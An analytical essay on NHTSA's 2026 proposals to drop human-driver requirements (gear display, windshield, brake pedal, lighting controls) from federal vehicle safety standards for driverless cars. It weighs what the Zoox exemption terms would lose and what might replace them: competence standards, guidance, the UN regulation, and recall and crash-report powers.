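Carmakers must fit a gear display so that drivers do not shift into the wrong gear and set off in the wrong direction. In a driverless car, software selects the gear, so there is no driver to misread the display. The requirement can be classed as paperwork for these cars because they are no less safe without the display. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) gives no estimate of the savings, partly because NHTSA expects that companies would otherwise apply for exemptions and leave the display out. The change therefore saves companies the work of applying for exemptions more than the cost of the display.

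The tire placard proposal, covered in National Law Review's *NHTSA's Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026), is even simpler because it changes only where the label goes.

The windshield proposal is different because a driverless car's sensors still need a clear view of the road. NHTSA argues, correctly, that the two standards exist to give a person a clear view through the glass. It recognises that frost or dirt can also block a sensor, and warns that failing to monitor and clear sensors "could constitute a vehicle safety defect". But NHTSA has to prove a defect after the car is on the road, and it has not proposed a test of sensor cleaning to replace the wiper test. Passengers also look through the glass before they open a door into traffic. NHTSA expects manufacturers to provide for that in some way, such as sensors that warn people getting out, but it would not require any particular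 method.

The same proposal would change the defrosting test for ordinary cars. A car must now clear 80% of the most important area of the windshield within 20 minutes and 95% of a larger area within 40. NHTSA wants to adopt a newer industry test, which would require a car to clear all of the important area and 80% of the larger one within 30 minutes. The newer test is stricter in some respects and looser in others, and a driver might wait longer for a usable view. NHTSA believes carmakers already use it, so the change may have no practical effect. But the proposal's title mentions automated vehicles, so someone who read only the title could miss a change to an existing safety rule for every new car.

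NHTSA quoted its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, as saying the first group of changes would "reduce costs and enhance safety". In its proposals on the gear display and the windshield, the agency claims only that the changes would not reduce safety.

### Brakes and the decision to brake

The brake proposal of June 2026 has drawn the most attention, partly because it would help Tesla, whose Cybercab is meant to have no steering wheel or pedals (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). NHTSA would keep the stopping-distance requirements and drop only the requirement for brake controls. This is sensible, because a pedal doesn't protect anyone if nobody will press it.

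According to Covington, NHTSA also acknowledged in the proposal that the standard does not address whether a car brakes when it should, which the agency called "an independent question". In the standard's basic test with cold brakes, a car travelling at 62 mph must stop within about 230 feet. At that speed it covers 91 feet every second, so if the software recognises a pedestrian one second late, the car needs about 320 feet to stop, yet it still passes the federal test.

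States license the human drivers who decide when to brake, but no federal standard covers the software that makes that decision in a car without a pedal. Waymo's cars already rely on such software even though they have pedals, so the brake proposal does not create this gap. It would, however, let companies build far more cars that depend on software alone.

Cars without brake pedals are also harder for the government to test independently. *How NHTSA's FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation* (Shete, 2026) says the proposal ends a 31-year-old assumption that every light vehicle has a foot-operated brake pedal. A government tester can buy any ordinary car and press the pedal. In a car without one, the tester needs another way to command a hard stop, and the manufacturer will probably have to supply it. An agency that checks companies' self-certification should be able to test a car without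 the company's help, so NHTSA would do well to settle this before it finishes the rule.

The comment period was due to end in late July, but NHTSA (2026) extended it by 30 days at a law firm's request. Until a final rule takes effect, the pedal requirement remains binding and companies can still seek exemptions, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*.

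### When a car no longer needs an exemption

In its announcement of the Zoox exemption, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA lists the standards it has proposed to change and those it plans to change. It writes that once this work is complete, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary".

The list covers seven of the eight standards from which Zoox is partly exempt, leaving out the one on glazing. In October NHTSA followed up with a proposal to drop manual lighting controls from the lighting standard, one of the seven, according to Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*. If NHTSA leaves the glazing standard unchanged, the federal conditions on Zoox's driving could end up depending on how clear its windows are, and Zoox could escape them by fitting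 different glass.

If NHTSA finishes all eight, Zoox could certify its new cars as compliant, as any carmaker does. The limits on weather, the rules for remote staff, the monthly reports and the power to order the fleet off the road would not apply to those cars, because NHTSA can impose those terms as conditions of a permission that Zoox would no longer need.

Rewriting the standards would also remove the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year for these cars. Congress has argued for years over raising the cap, but NHTSA could make this change without a vote in Congress. The change would end the ban on selling these cars to the public as well. A private owner has no team of remote assistants and may not notice when snow has covered a sensor.

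The exemption terms have limited value. They last two years, and NHTSA can loosen them by letter. A company can avoid them entirely by putting an unused steering wheel in its robotaxi, so they apply to Zoox and not to Waymo regardless of how well either car drives. Ending that distinction is reasonable, but NHTSA would do it by giving every driverless car the lighter treatment, when it could instead set conditions for all of them.

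NHTSA could keep some of the terms without a new standard. Its crash-reporting order is based on a general power to demand information, so the agency could move Zoox's monthly reporting requirement into that order. It would normally have to write a rule to set weather limits or require remote staff for compliant cars.

### What might replace the terms

The most important candidate is the planned rulemaking on driving competence. Claims Journal quotes Morrison as saying that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. He has to aim for that because American law requires vehicle standards to be objective. Some driving skills can be tested objectively. For example, Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA could park a bus on a track, switch on its lights, send a car towards it at a fixed speed and record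 whether the car stops. But a company can tune its software to pass a fixed list of tests, and its cars may still cause a fatal crash in a situation that nobody thought to test.

In December 2020, NHTSA asked for comments on a framework for defining and assessing the safety of automated driving. By July 2026, it was preparing to ask for comments again. Over roughly the same period, its search for barriers led to a final rule in 2022 and the proposals of 2026.

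To speed up the work, NHTSA is funding a consortium called A2SCEND, run with an affiliate of SAE, the engineers' standards body. The consortium has $5 million and three years to gather data for the first performance standards. That is a small budget for the task, although companies may contribute expertise. Three years from the announcement is mid-2029, but Morrison wants the requirements finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA would have to write them before the consortium is done, or use interim results.

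The law also makes it quicker to remove a requirement than to add one. A new vehicle standard normally takes effect between 180 days and a year after NHTSA issues it. If the agency issued the competence standard on the last day of the term, it would not take effect until July 2029 at the earliest, and carmakers usually get longer. NHTSA has suggested that the shift-display change could take effect on publication because it relieves a restriction. If the last of the hardware changes took effect at the end of 2027, driverless cars would go at least a year and a half without the exemption terms or a driving standard. Under the ten-for-one order, a standard that adds costs also needs savings to offset them. Removing the shift-display requirement counts as one of the ten, but NHTSA has not quantified the savings.

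Updated guidance should come sooner. The agency is rewriting its main advice to developers for the first time since 2017, and has asked for comments on how cars should behave around emergency crews and after a crash, on remote assistance, and on how companies manage safety. Those subjects overlap with the Zoox terms. But guidance is not binding, so Zoox's current requirements would become recommendations for it and its rivals.

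The most complete written replacement is a global technical regulation for automated driving systems, which the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved on June 24, 2026, with American support. The draft that NHTSA put out for comment in January covered the driving itself, the interaction between the system and its users, the company's methods for managing safety and testing, and monitoring after deployment. It also required a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

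According to Covington, the forum approved amendments to about 90 other UN regulations at the same time, to adapt them to driverless vehicles. It therefore removed human-driver requirements while adding new requirements for the software, a combination NHTSA has not yet adopted. Each country still has to bring the rules into its own law.

Adopting the UN text in the United States would take a full rulemaking. Countries that signed the underlying agreement are expected to begin the adoption process, but they can decline if they explain why in writing. A safety case is also a poor fit for the American system, because somebody has to judge whether its argument holds up, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles against tests with a clear pass or fail. NHTSA describes its project as the world's first driving standards that can meet the American objectivity requirement, which suggests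 it does not plan to copy the UN text. It could still borrow parts, such as the monitoring after deployment.

Congress could settle the matter by passing the SELF DRIVE Act, which would let companies leave out manual controls and direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles. The bill has stalled. In May 2026, a House committee approved a separate bill with safety requirements for driverless commercial vehicles, including incident reports, but it does not direct NHTSA to write similar requirements for cars.

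NHTSA's October lighting proposal shows how limited a new provision can be. It would let driverless cars carry blue-green lamps that signal to other road users when the software is in control, but according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, a car without them would still be legal.

### Recalls and crash reports

NHTSA replies that its main powers do not depend on exemptions. When it announced the brake proposal, it stressed that it can still oversee recalls and investigate unsafe automated driving, according to J. J. Keller's *Commonsense update to AV brake pedal requirements* (2026). Companies must still report crashes, and the agency plans to put most of the reporting order into permanent regulations. These safeguards already apply to Waymo and Avride, which operate without any exemption terms, and crash reports led NHTSA to investigate Avride.

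However, they start later and work more slowly than the terms would. Avride's recall came 105 days after the investigation opened. In that time, a fleet of 5,000 robotaxis driving 137 miles a day each would cover about 72 million miles. NHTSA would move faster on an obvious danger, and companies often stop their cars voluntarily, as Waymo did on freeways. But under the exemption, the agency can order Zoox to stop.

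Crash reports also leave out many problems that don't cause a crash. In July Morrison told developers that their cars must stop obstructing emergency crews, and said NHTSA would meet them about it. If an exempt fleet were blocking fire engines, the agency could change the fleet's operating terms. For cars that comply with the standards, it has to persuade the company to fix the problem or show that the behaviour is a safety defect.

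NHTSA could avoid most of this loss by choosing the order in which it finishes the rules. Delaying the changes to the gear display and the tire placard would have no benefit. The windshield exception could wait until NHTSA adds a short performance requirement, for example that a car must detect a blocked sensor and pull over safely if it cannot clear it. The agency could finish the brake rule once it knows how to test a car without a brake pedal, and hold back the last of the eight changes until the competence standard is in force. Until then, companies like Zoox would keep their exemptions and the conditions attached to them.
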